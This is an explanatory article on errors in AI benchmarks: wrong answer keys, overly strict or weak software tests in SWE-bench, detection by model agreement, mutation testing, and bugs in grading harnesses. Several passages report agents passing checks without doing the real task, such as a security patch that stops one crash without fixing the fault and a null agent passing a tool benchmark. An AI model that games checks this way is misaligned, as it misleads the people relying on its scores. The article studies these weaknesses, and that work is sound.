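On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were correct, but held back new scores until people had finished a thorough review. The corrected version came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. The figure may have risen because the reviewers found more fatal errors or because the 42% includes lesser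 ones. The table shows the size of the original benchmark, calculated from Epoch's counts, with the hardest problems in Tier 4.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The share of problems with errors was similar in Tier 4 and the easier tiers, but Epoch dropped 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others.

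FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. If every one of the 147 errors led the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original version. Corrections can therefore change a score substantially without any change in the model. For example, a model that solved 18 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, all of them free of errors, would have scored 36%. If it had also been marked wrong for correct answers to the 12 problems that were later corrected, its new score would be 30 out of 43, or 70%.

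The effect on rank depends on how often each model happens to match the wrong keys. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and c the rate at which it matches the wrong keys. Its score is

s = (1 − e)a + ec

and the gap between two models is

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(c₁ − c₂)

When both models match the wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The weaker model overtakes the stronger one only if its rate of matching wrong keys is higher by more than (1 − e)/e times the true lead. With 3% of keys wrong, that is 32 times the lead, which is implausible unless the two models are almost level, but with 42% wrong it is only 1.4 times.

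Published corrections mostly fit this pattern. After its audit of medical questions, *From Small to Large* removed 125 that looked faulty. Every model's accuracy rose by two to three points, and the order of the 12 models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% moved 0.3 points apart. METR's revision changed individual estimates much more. METR lists both old and new time horizons for seven models. Among these, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, yet the order of the seven did not change. METR's estimate of the speed of progress did change, with time horizons for models since 2023 doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR had also added 73 tasks and changed its software, so faulty tasks explain only an unknown part of these changes.

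The threshold tasks are an exception, because whether a model lost credit depended on how closely it followed instructions. A fault whose effect depends on how a model behaves can change the ranking even when it affects few tasks.

A small error in the level of a score also matters when the claim is about very high reliability. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) considers time horizons at 99% success instead of 50%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. METR concludes that measuring 99% time horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far less than 1% of the tasks mislabelled.

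### Agreement between models as a detector

Checking 14,000 questions by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors look for signs of where the errors are. One of the best signs is several models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint of 1 December 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and, as EconoTimes reports, found 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer against the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong on every one. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

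The reasoning behind this detector is a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose each model answers 90% of questions correctly, its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, and the models err independently. If the key is right, the chance that all 12 pick the same wrong option is

3 × (0.1/3)¹² ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁸

If the key is wrong, the chance that all 12 models agree on the true answer is 0.9¹², or 28%. In this ideal case, unanimous disagreement with the key would almost certainly mean that the key is wrong. But the detector would still miss 72% of wrong keys, because one model's error breaks the agreement.

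Real models do not err independently, because they learn from overlapping text, which can teach them the same misconception. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often panels of eight AI candidates were wrong when all eight agreed on the answer to a medical question. The rate was between 13% and 22% on three benchmarks and 79% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. If those rates rely on the published answer keys, some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the keys, but that could hardly account for most of the 79%. Agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct when the question is well within the models' ability, as most of MMLU now is, but poor evidence when they find the question very hard.

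To separate sound agreement from shared error, the same study retrieved documents that argued against the panel's answer and asked the panel again. Panels that had been wrong changed their answer in 14% to 26.5% of cases, and panels that had been right in 3.3% to 5.5%. Merely telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Asking again with new evidence therefore helps to decide which disputes a person should read first, although most of the wrong panels kept their answer.

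Auditors can also loosen the rule. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key for 94 of the questions that all 12 models failed. The audit counted 59 of the 94 (63%) as faulty. The second reviewer's own answer matched the models' on 45 of the 94. A looser rule flags more questions but also produces more false alarms, so it makes sense only if someone will examine each flagged question.

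A single strong model can expose an error in the answer key if it shows its working. Suppose a physicist writes a long calculation for a benchmark and records the final answer. If a model reaches a different answer, the grader marks it wrong, but the mistake could just as well be in the physicist's solution. Someone has to go through both derivations and find the step where they differ, because a majority vote can't settle which answer is right.

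### What an audit of disputed answers leaves out

All 63 resolved disputes in MMLU were errors in the answer key, but this 100% rate applies only to questions that 12 models had already picked out. The 63 errors make up 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, which is a minimum because the audit did not check any question on which a model agreed with the key.

The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys an earlier review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected. According to EconoTimes, all 12 models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of them, so checking for unanimous disagreement with the key missed the other 51.

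| Wrong keys | All 12 models opposed the key | At least one did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already corrected by MMLU-Redux | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Found only by Yue and Vance | 29 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 63 | Unknown | Unknown |

The table shows 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. The method ecologists use to count fish from two catches gives a rough estimate of how many more both reviews missed. The detector found 34 of the 85 errors that experts found, or 40%. If it found 40% of all errors, and it found 63, the total is 63 ÷ 0.4, or about 158, which leaves about 44 still undetected. Sampling error in the 40% alone gives a range of about 125 to 213 for the total. The true total is higher than estimated if the errors experts notice are easier than the rest for models to find.

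Auditing only failures also biases scores upward, because each correction turns a fail into a pass. If the answer key is wrong and a model makes the same mistake, the model's wrong answer still counts as correct. The regrading of CORE-Bench had this weakness because it concentrated on tasks the agent had failed.

Auditors can also change the ranking if they review one model's failures and not another's. *The Shared Word* first checked the wrong answers of only a few models and one person, which was unfair to the others because their valid alternatives would stay marked as wrong. The experiments produced 18,866 different wrong answers in total, too many to read. The paper therefore checked every unreviewed answer that appeared at least six times, added the valid ones to the key, and rescored every model. Rare correct answers can still lose credit under this rule, whichever model gives them.

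A random sample fills the gap that selection leaves. Auditors can check every disputed question and then a random selection of the rest. If group h contains N questions, and the auditors find x wrong keys among the n they check, the estimated total is the sum over all groups of

N × (x/n)

Suppose experts checked 300 of the 5,337 undisputed MMLU questions and found five wrong keys. The estimate for all 5,337 would be 5,337 × 5/300, or 89, and adding the 63 gives a total of 152. With only five errors in the sample, the 95% range for the total would be wide, from about 90 to 270. Still, the estimate would not depend on which models the auditors had, and it would include wrong keys that every model accepts.

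The medical audit roughly followed this plan. It covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models failed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 solved. The three groups were shuffled together. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was not told which group a question came from and saw no model's answer. It had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key against each flag, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 136 flags, 125 stood.

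Flags held up on 60 of the 445 questions that divided the leading models (13%) and on at least 59 of the 107 that every model failed (55%). The totals in *From Small to Large* imply that they held up on at most six of the 60 questions that every model solved. Auditing only the questions that every model failed would therefore have made the benchmark look far more flawed than it was. Most of the 60 flags on questions that divided the models concerned ambiguity, and only four concerned a wrong answer key.

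*When Local Definitions Are Missing* reports an even worse result, with 14 of 27 reviewed keys invalid or unsupported by the source text. Its authors targeted 17 of the 27 and chose the other ten as controls, and they warn that the 27 are not a random sample. When checking showed that one question needed a different answer, they removed the question and did not apply scores produced under the old key to the new one.

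### Automated auditors

Language models can now do much of the first reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which has models cross-check all the parts of a task, including the instructions and the evaluation script. An auditor can add agents' solutions or records of their runs as further evidence. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. On a 50-task subset of BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, its findings exactly matched 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified. Auditing 50 complex tasks cost under $15.

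The 83.3% is BenchGuard's best result. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a rival, ABA, and tests it on the same faults. It reports 54.2% as BenchGuard's best single-model result on the BIXBench subset, so the higher figure presumably pools several models. The paper's table uses the strict standard, which does not count partial matches.

| On the BIXBench subset | Expert-identified faults found | Findings that match such a fault |
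|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| ABA, same model | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Some unmatched findings only partly overlap with a listed fault, and others may be real faults that the experts missed, as Tu and colleagues report some of BenchGuard's were. The second column therefore does not mean that half or more of the findings were false alarms. A person has to read the unmatched findings to tell how many were.

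The selection problem also affects the lists of known faults that researchers use to test these tools. ABA found ten of the 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, as many as the best single model in BenchGuard. If BenchGuard itself found those 12, the list leaves out faults that AI auditors tend to miss, and the score of ten out of 12 mostly measures how far two similar auditors agree.

Labels from a separate expert review provide a harder test of automatic flagging. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its automatic signals with the MMLU-Redux labels on 373 questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. The best-documented combination joined an LLM classifier to a check on how models respond when noise is added to a question. It flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine, which is 15 times the rate expected from picking questions at random.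 Reviewing only the flagged questions cuts the reading from 373 questions to 11 but misses the other five flawed ones.

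## Software tests and other programmed graders

A coding benchmark grades a bug fix by running software tests on the changed program. It can't compare the fix with one recorded answer, because programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways. The tests replace an answer key, but they are harder to check because each one examines only a small part of what a correct program should do.

### How tests grade a change

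SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for most of these benchmarks. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue that a user reported and a developer resolved with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. The pull request supplies the reference solution and the tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The harness then runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines as follows.

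| Set | Before the reference solution | After it | What a pass is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL_TO_PASS | Fails | Passes | The change resolves the issue |
| PASS_TO_PASS | Passes | Passes | The change has not broken anything else |

The agent has to pass every test in both sets. In a simple task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The FAIL_TO_PASS test runs kernS on that expression and checks the result, so any working repair should pass.

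In many tasks, the developer who wrote the tests was checking one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. A single failed test is enough to reject a patch, so one unfair test can cause a correct patch to be rejected.

### When the tests and the task disagree

An **overly strict test** requires a detail of the code that the task never mentions. For example, the task pylint-4551 is to add support for type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value each variable holds, to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The developer's solution added a function named get_annotation, which the test file imports by name. If an agent's code reads type hints correctly but uses another name for the function, the test file stops with an import error before any tests run.

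A **test of an unstated requirement** checks for behaviour that the task never requested. SymPy's nthroot_mod function finds the values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. In sympy-18199, the reported issue is that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues in the function, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only the missing zero, so an agent that fixes only that issue will fail the tests.

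A **low-coverage test** leaves part of the requested behaviour unchecked. The task seaborn-3010 requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its x and y data, but the developer's test used only data with missing values in both. An IBM agent passed with a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test with a missing value in x alone. With ten data points and one missing x value, the patch is left with nine x values and ten y values, so the program stops with an error.

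Tests that are too strict or that check unstated requirements reject correct solutions, while tests with low coverage accept incorrect ones. Running the reference solution would not reveal any of these faults.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three developers rating each one. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three raters gave a 2 or 3 on either measure or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

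The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that rise could have come from keeping easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening removed impossible ones. The screening mainly guarded against false fails, because neither scale covered tests that accept wrong solutions, although developers could mention this in a free-text comment.

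By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

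| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests of unstated requirements | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of Verified's tasks were flawed.

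If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the 80.9% that models had reached. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named edit_only that the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, a web framework. Passing such an unfair test may be a sign that the model was trained on the solution. OpenAI gave this contamination as its other reason for abandoning Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

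A small check in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is compatible with the audit, though the two seem to conflict. Developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that Verified's grader had failed. They found valid patches for only one task. One in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, and an agent can write a bad patch for a task that also has a bad test. For its audit, OpenAI also chose tasks on which unfair tests were especially likely.

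SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks, but it also takes the tasks and their tests from the history of software projects. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis.

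| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 with low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, about five months after making it.

The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, and that disagreement could account for most of the 49-task gap. This may be because an overly strict test leaves evidence, such as an import error in a model's failed attempt, whereas a low-coverage test produces an ordinary pass. To notice low coverage, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that the tests would accept. The engineers may also have been readier to find faults because they saw only flagged tasks, and OpenAI does not mention mixing in sound ones as controls. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that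 the filter had let through.

### Datacurve's comparison of two graders

Two months before OpenAI's second audit, Datacurve published a comparison of SWE-Bench Pro's grader with that of its own new benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then read each patch and judged whether it solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, its verdict differed from the test result in about 32% of trials.

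VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. A reader would take these as error rates, meaning that 8.5% of wrong patches passed and 24% of correct patches failed. Simple arithmetic rules that out. If c is the share of patches that are correct, the overall disagreement would be

24% × c + 8.5% × (1 − c)

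This is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed 24%. If both figures are instead shares of all trials, they add up to 32.5%, which matches the reported total of 32% apart from rounding.

Error rates calculated from shares of all trials are higher than the shares themselves. The false-fail rate is 24% divided by c, and the false-pass rate is 8.5% divided by 1 − c.

| Share of patches that are correct | Correct patches that fail | Wrong patches that pass |
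|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 30% | 43% |

Under any of these assumptions, the average score would be 15.5 points too low, because errors in the tests lower it by 24 points and raise it by 8.5.

These results depend on the analyser being right, and it was an LLM that made errors of its own. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result. Its analyser disagreed with DeepSWE's tests in only 1.4% of trials, but the company produced the tests and the analysis, so both may reflect the same view of what each task requires.

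The effective sample is also smaller than 900 trials, because one overly strict test can fail correct patches from every model. If the trials were independent, the 95% range around 32% would be roughly 29% to 35%. If all 30 trials on a task were right or wrong together, the range would be 15% to 49%. OpenAI's audit supports the conclusion that SWE-Bench Pro's grading is poor, but its similar figure of 30% doesn't confirm Datacurve's 32%. OpenAI counted broken tasks, which can still give many correct verdicts, while Datacurve counted wrong verdicts.

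### Measuring false passes with extra tests

False fails are fairly easy to investigate because someone can read the failed attempts. A false pass looks like any other success, so evaluators have to search for it. They can add tests, plant known defects, or ask experts to review work that passed.

UTBoost, a tool by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, takes the first approach. It uses GPT-4o to write new tests for a task, then runs them on the reference solution and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. When a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests missed something. The method found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

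They also found a fault in the program that reads test results from the log. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name and miss the real test. Across the two benchmarks, correcting this fault and adding the new tests exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed.

Ranks changed for 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Most of the score changes were small, but the top two scores on Verified were so close that a correction of about one point removed the lead. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo at 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

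UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it compares passing patches with the reference solution. It also finds only the mistakes that existing agents have made, and future agents may make others.

### Planting defects in correct code

Mutation testing measures what a set of tests can catch without waiting for an agent to make a mistake. It extends the control of damaged reference solutions to many copies of a correct program, each with a planted defect. The copies are called mutants, and the tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails. The score leaves out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original:

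mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

If a tester makes 40 mutants, finds that 4 are equivalent, and sees the tests catch 27 of the rest, the score is 27/36, or 75%.

Checking whether tests fail on deliberately broken code tells an evaluator more than code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *SWE Atlas* (2026) shows why with a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The paper replaced the function's body with a command to return 0. The broken function still passed, because the test used messages that the program had already seen and the correct behaviour was to do nothing. A test that required the function to delete messages would have caught the defect, because the mailbox should shrink from three messages to one.

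*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to all of SWE-bench Verified. It altered the reference solutions using 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with "false" or changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and also had a language model write ten subtly wrong versions of each solution. Versions that seemed equivalent to the original were filtered out. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong version passed every test. The fixed rules exposed gaps in the tests for 50 tasks, and the language model's versions did so for 380.

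Of the 77 affected tasks examined more closely, 43 had tests that tried too few inputs, which was the most common weakness. For example, one fix passes several security settings to another program, but its test tries only one. In another 15 tasks, the tests skipped part of the code that the fix had changed.

The 77% figure doesn't mean that most passes on Verified are false, because the language model could see the existing tests and was told to write wrong versions that would probably pass them. An agent trying to fix the bug isn't looking for gaps in the tests. When Li and colleagues added 1,014 tests to 211 of the tasks and regraded the ten leading agents, scores fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

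In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran, then used planted defects to find further gaps. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. One task required converting a database password to text before passing it on. Twenty-five patches that left out the conversion had passed because the only test used a password that was already text.

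| Method | Verified tasks with stronger tests | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 26 | Leading agent down 1.4 points |
| Probe to Generate | 211 | Top ten agents down 4.2% to 9.0% |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | Top 30 agents down 14.6 points on average |

The results are hard to compare directly because UTBoost used the December 2024 leaderboard and the other two used later agents. Each method's new tests may also miss some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. To reduce false rejections, Li and colleagues rewrote each reference solution without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discarded any new test that the rewritten version failed. This removes tests that depend on a name inside the reference solution, but the remaining tests may still reject a correct solution with a different design.

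A better check would use correct and wrong patches from many agents. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for 619 tasks and reports the tests' sensitivity (how often they accept correct patches) and specificity (how often they reject wrong ones). Low specificity is a risk when developers have AI write the missing tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from written specifications, and the strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the planted defects.

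The evidence now shows that Verified's tests err in both directions. OpenAI examined tasks that models failed and found tests that were too strict, while the mutation studies examined what the tests accepted and found tests that were too weak. A single task can have both problems if its tests require a specific function name but don't check how the function handles unusual inputs. The problem also occurs on harder tasks. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for a similar share of a 150-task sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents score much lower.

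### Asking maintainers to review passing patches

The third way to look for false passes is expert review. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified and gave them 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, along with the 31 that had failed. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

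As a control, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points below the automated ones on average. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass automated grading.

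That half is too high as an estimate of false passes, because maintainers could also reject a patch for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench wasn't designed to measure. A pass is false only if the patch didn't solve the issue or broke other code. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The study is more useful as a warning that a pass doesn't mean a maintainer would accept the patch. A company that reads a 60% score as "60% of issues resolved to a maintainer's satisfaction" will expect too much, even if every test is sound.

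### Programs that pass on too few kinds of input

Even a large set of tests can have low coverage if the tests are all alike. In KernelBench, models write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The benchmark grades each kernel by fuzz testing, which means running it and a trusted kernel on randomly generated inputs and comparing the outputs. KernelBench varied the numbers in each input but never the input's shape or memory layout, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of these kernels and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

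The random values can also be uninformative. Relu, a common function in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every random input is negative, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues' checklist therefore requires inputs that affect the output, as well as a range of values, data types and memory layouts.

Benchmarks for security repairs have often tested each patch with a single input. A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually supplies a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program, and the grader passes a patch if that input no longer causes a crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent passed this check on mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, without fixing the fault.

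When a Ruby function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler has to pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program still treated them as a list, so it read the wrong area of memory and crashed. The developer corrected the number, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash that the first argument was a list. With this check, the original input no longer crashed the program, but a similar operation on arrays still did. If the first argument was itself a list, the program silently continued with the wrong values.

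PatchBench adds two checks. It tries related inputs that also trigger the fault, and it tests whether the program behaves like the correctly patched version on normal inputs. The results for the three best agents show how much each check matters.

| What the patch has to do | Pass rate of the top three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original crash | Over 97% |
| Also stop related crashes | 75–82% |
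| Also preserve normal behaviour | About half |

Across all 11 agents, checking only the original crash made the solve rate 1.83 times too high on average. Other benchmarks would probably show a smaller effect, because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose real cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They wanted to penalise agents that patch only the place where the program crashes.

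A Northwestern University study from October 2026 did not report choosing bugs this way, but it also found a large gap. It tested agents on 112 security bugs from 84 projects and graded their patches with the tests that maintainers had added alongside the real fix. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest Claude model in the study stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. About a third of the patches that stopped a crash therefore failed those tests. In a PHP example, one patch prevents the crash by raising an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which also blocks calls that PHP should accept.

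Some of that third may be false fails. The maintainers' tests come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's, and OpenAI found that many of SWE-bench's tests enforce details a correct solution doesn't need. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), who argue for using maintainers' tests on security patches, acknowledge that these tests can encode coding style and conventions. The October study itself found a correct fix that failed because a test the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' test file. Finding the true rate of false passes would require reading the patches that failed.

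### Checking the result of a tool call

Programs also grade agents that use tools to change records, make bookings or look up information. These programs usually run database and text checks like those in τ-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four benchmarks for such agents with those of three experts who read the full record of each trial. Two of the benchmarks use programmed checks and two use LLM judges.

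| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function-call and state checks | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

In one false fail from τ²-bench, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the remaining ones. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made every expected change to the database. The grader still failed the agent because it didn't write "1628", a total that included the two cancelled reservations.

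In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the grader required only that the database stay the same. The same weakness let a null agent pass tasks in the original τ-bench. BFCL has the opposite problem. It can fail an agent over a difference in punctuation or in a record unrelated to the request.

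Scores on LiveMCPBench were also unstable, ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 complete runs with the same model and settings. The agent behaved differently each time, and the judge wrote new grading criteria for every run, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

There is also some reason to question the experts' verdicts. The experts spent a combined 89 hours on the review, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three read every record, each spent less than four minutes on it on average, which is quick for a long series of tool calls. The audit used only one model on each benchmark, and another model might trigger different errors.

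Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses a program to check the facts of the final state and an LLM judge only to assess qualities such as clear communication. The judge cannot overturn a failed check. Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of 420 trials, and all 19 disagreements were false fails. Its higher agreement is encouraging evidence for the design, but it can't be compared directly with the other four because it used different tasks and models.

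## The harness code, the environment and the scaffold

A benchmark with sound tasks and a sound grader can still give a wrong score if there are faults in the software that passes each task to the model, runs the environment and sends the answer to the grader.

### Prompts, parsers and scoring code

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a particular format. If a harness formats its prompts differently, or splits the text differently into tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), the model may answer badly or keep writing past its answer. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from LM Eval, a popular open-source harness. Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with one software library and 0.070 with another, because the libraries handled tokens and text generation in incompatible ways.

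An evaluator can catch this by sending a few dozen questions through both libraries, comparing the outputs, and reading the exact text that reaches the model. Comparing two harnesses also helps. Users noticed that LM Eval and OpenCompass gave the same model different MMLU scores, and traced the difference to prompt templates and scoring rules.

A harness can also miss a correct answer. It usually has to extract the final answer from a longer text, and the parser that does this only recognizes certain forms. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the parser requires the answer to start with "Answer:". If the instructions don't mention this, a model that solves the problem and writes "The result is 12" scores zero. Evaluators can test a parser with correct answers written in several ways. They should also record "no answer found" separately from "wrong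 answer". If the parser finds nothing in 9% of one model's outputs and always finds an answer in another's, parsing could account for up to nine percentage points of the gap between their scores.

Even when the right answer arrives, the scoring code may do the wrong sum. Intersection over union (IoU), a metric for image recognition, compares the pixels that a model labels as an object with the pixels that belong to it:

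IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the object's pixels that the model found, FN counts the ones it missed, and FP counts the pixels it wrongly added. Zhao and colleagues describe a version in a Hugging Face library that left out FP. Suppose a cat fills 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image and the model labels the whole image as cat. The correct score for the cat is 100/1,000, or 10%, but the faulty code gives 100/100, or 100%. A deliberately bad labelling like this one would make a good negative control. The bug produced no error message, and a user found it by comparing the output with that of another implementation.

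Bugs in shared code can affect many tasks at once. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 34 tasks from a benchmark then in development. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of those tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

### Bug reports from 57 harnesses

Zhao and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how often such problems occur. They studied 57 open-source harnesses, each with at least 500 stars on GitHub and some activity in the past year. By January 2026, users and developers had filed 19,638 issues about these harnesses, including bug reports, questions and feature requests. Of these issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. Two researchers sorted a random sample by cause, and a language model classified the rest after they had checked it against their labels.

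| Cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24% |
| Missing, incomplete or outdated documentation | 20% |
| Weak or missing checks on inputs, outputs or state | 17% |
| Algorithmic error (the code runs but gives a wrong result) | 8% |
| Change or outage in outside software or services | 8% |
| Wrong or lost configuration settings | 7% |
| Unsupported platform, software version or hardware | 5% |
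| Design that blocks a needed change | 3% |
| Mismatch between connected components | 3% |
| Mishandled memory, processors or connections | 3% |

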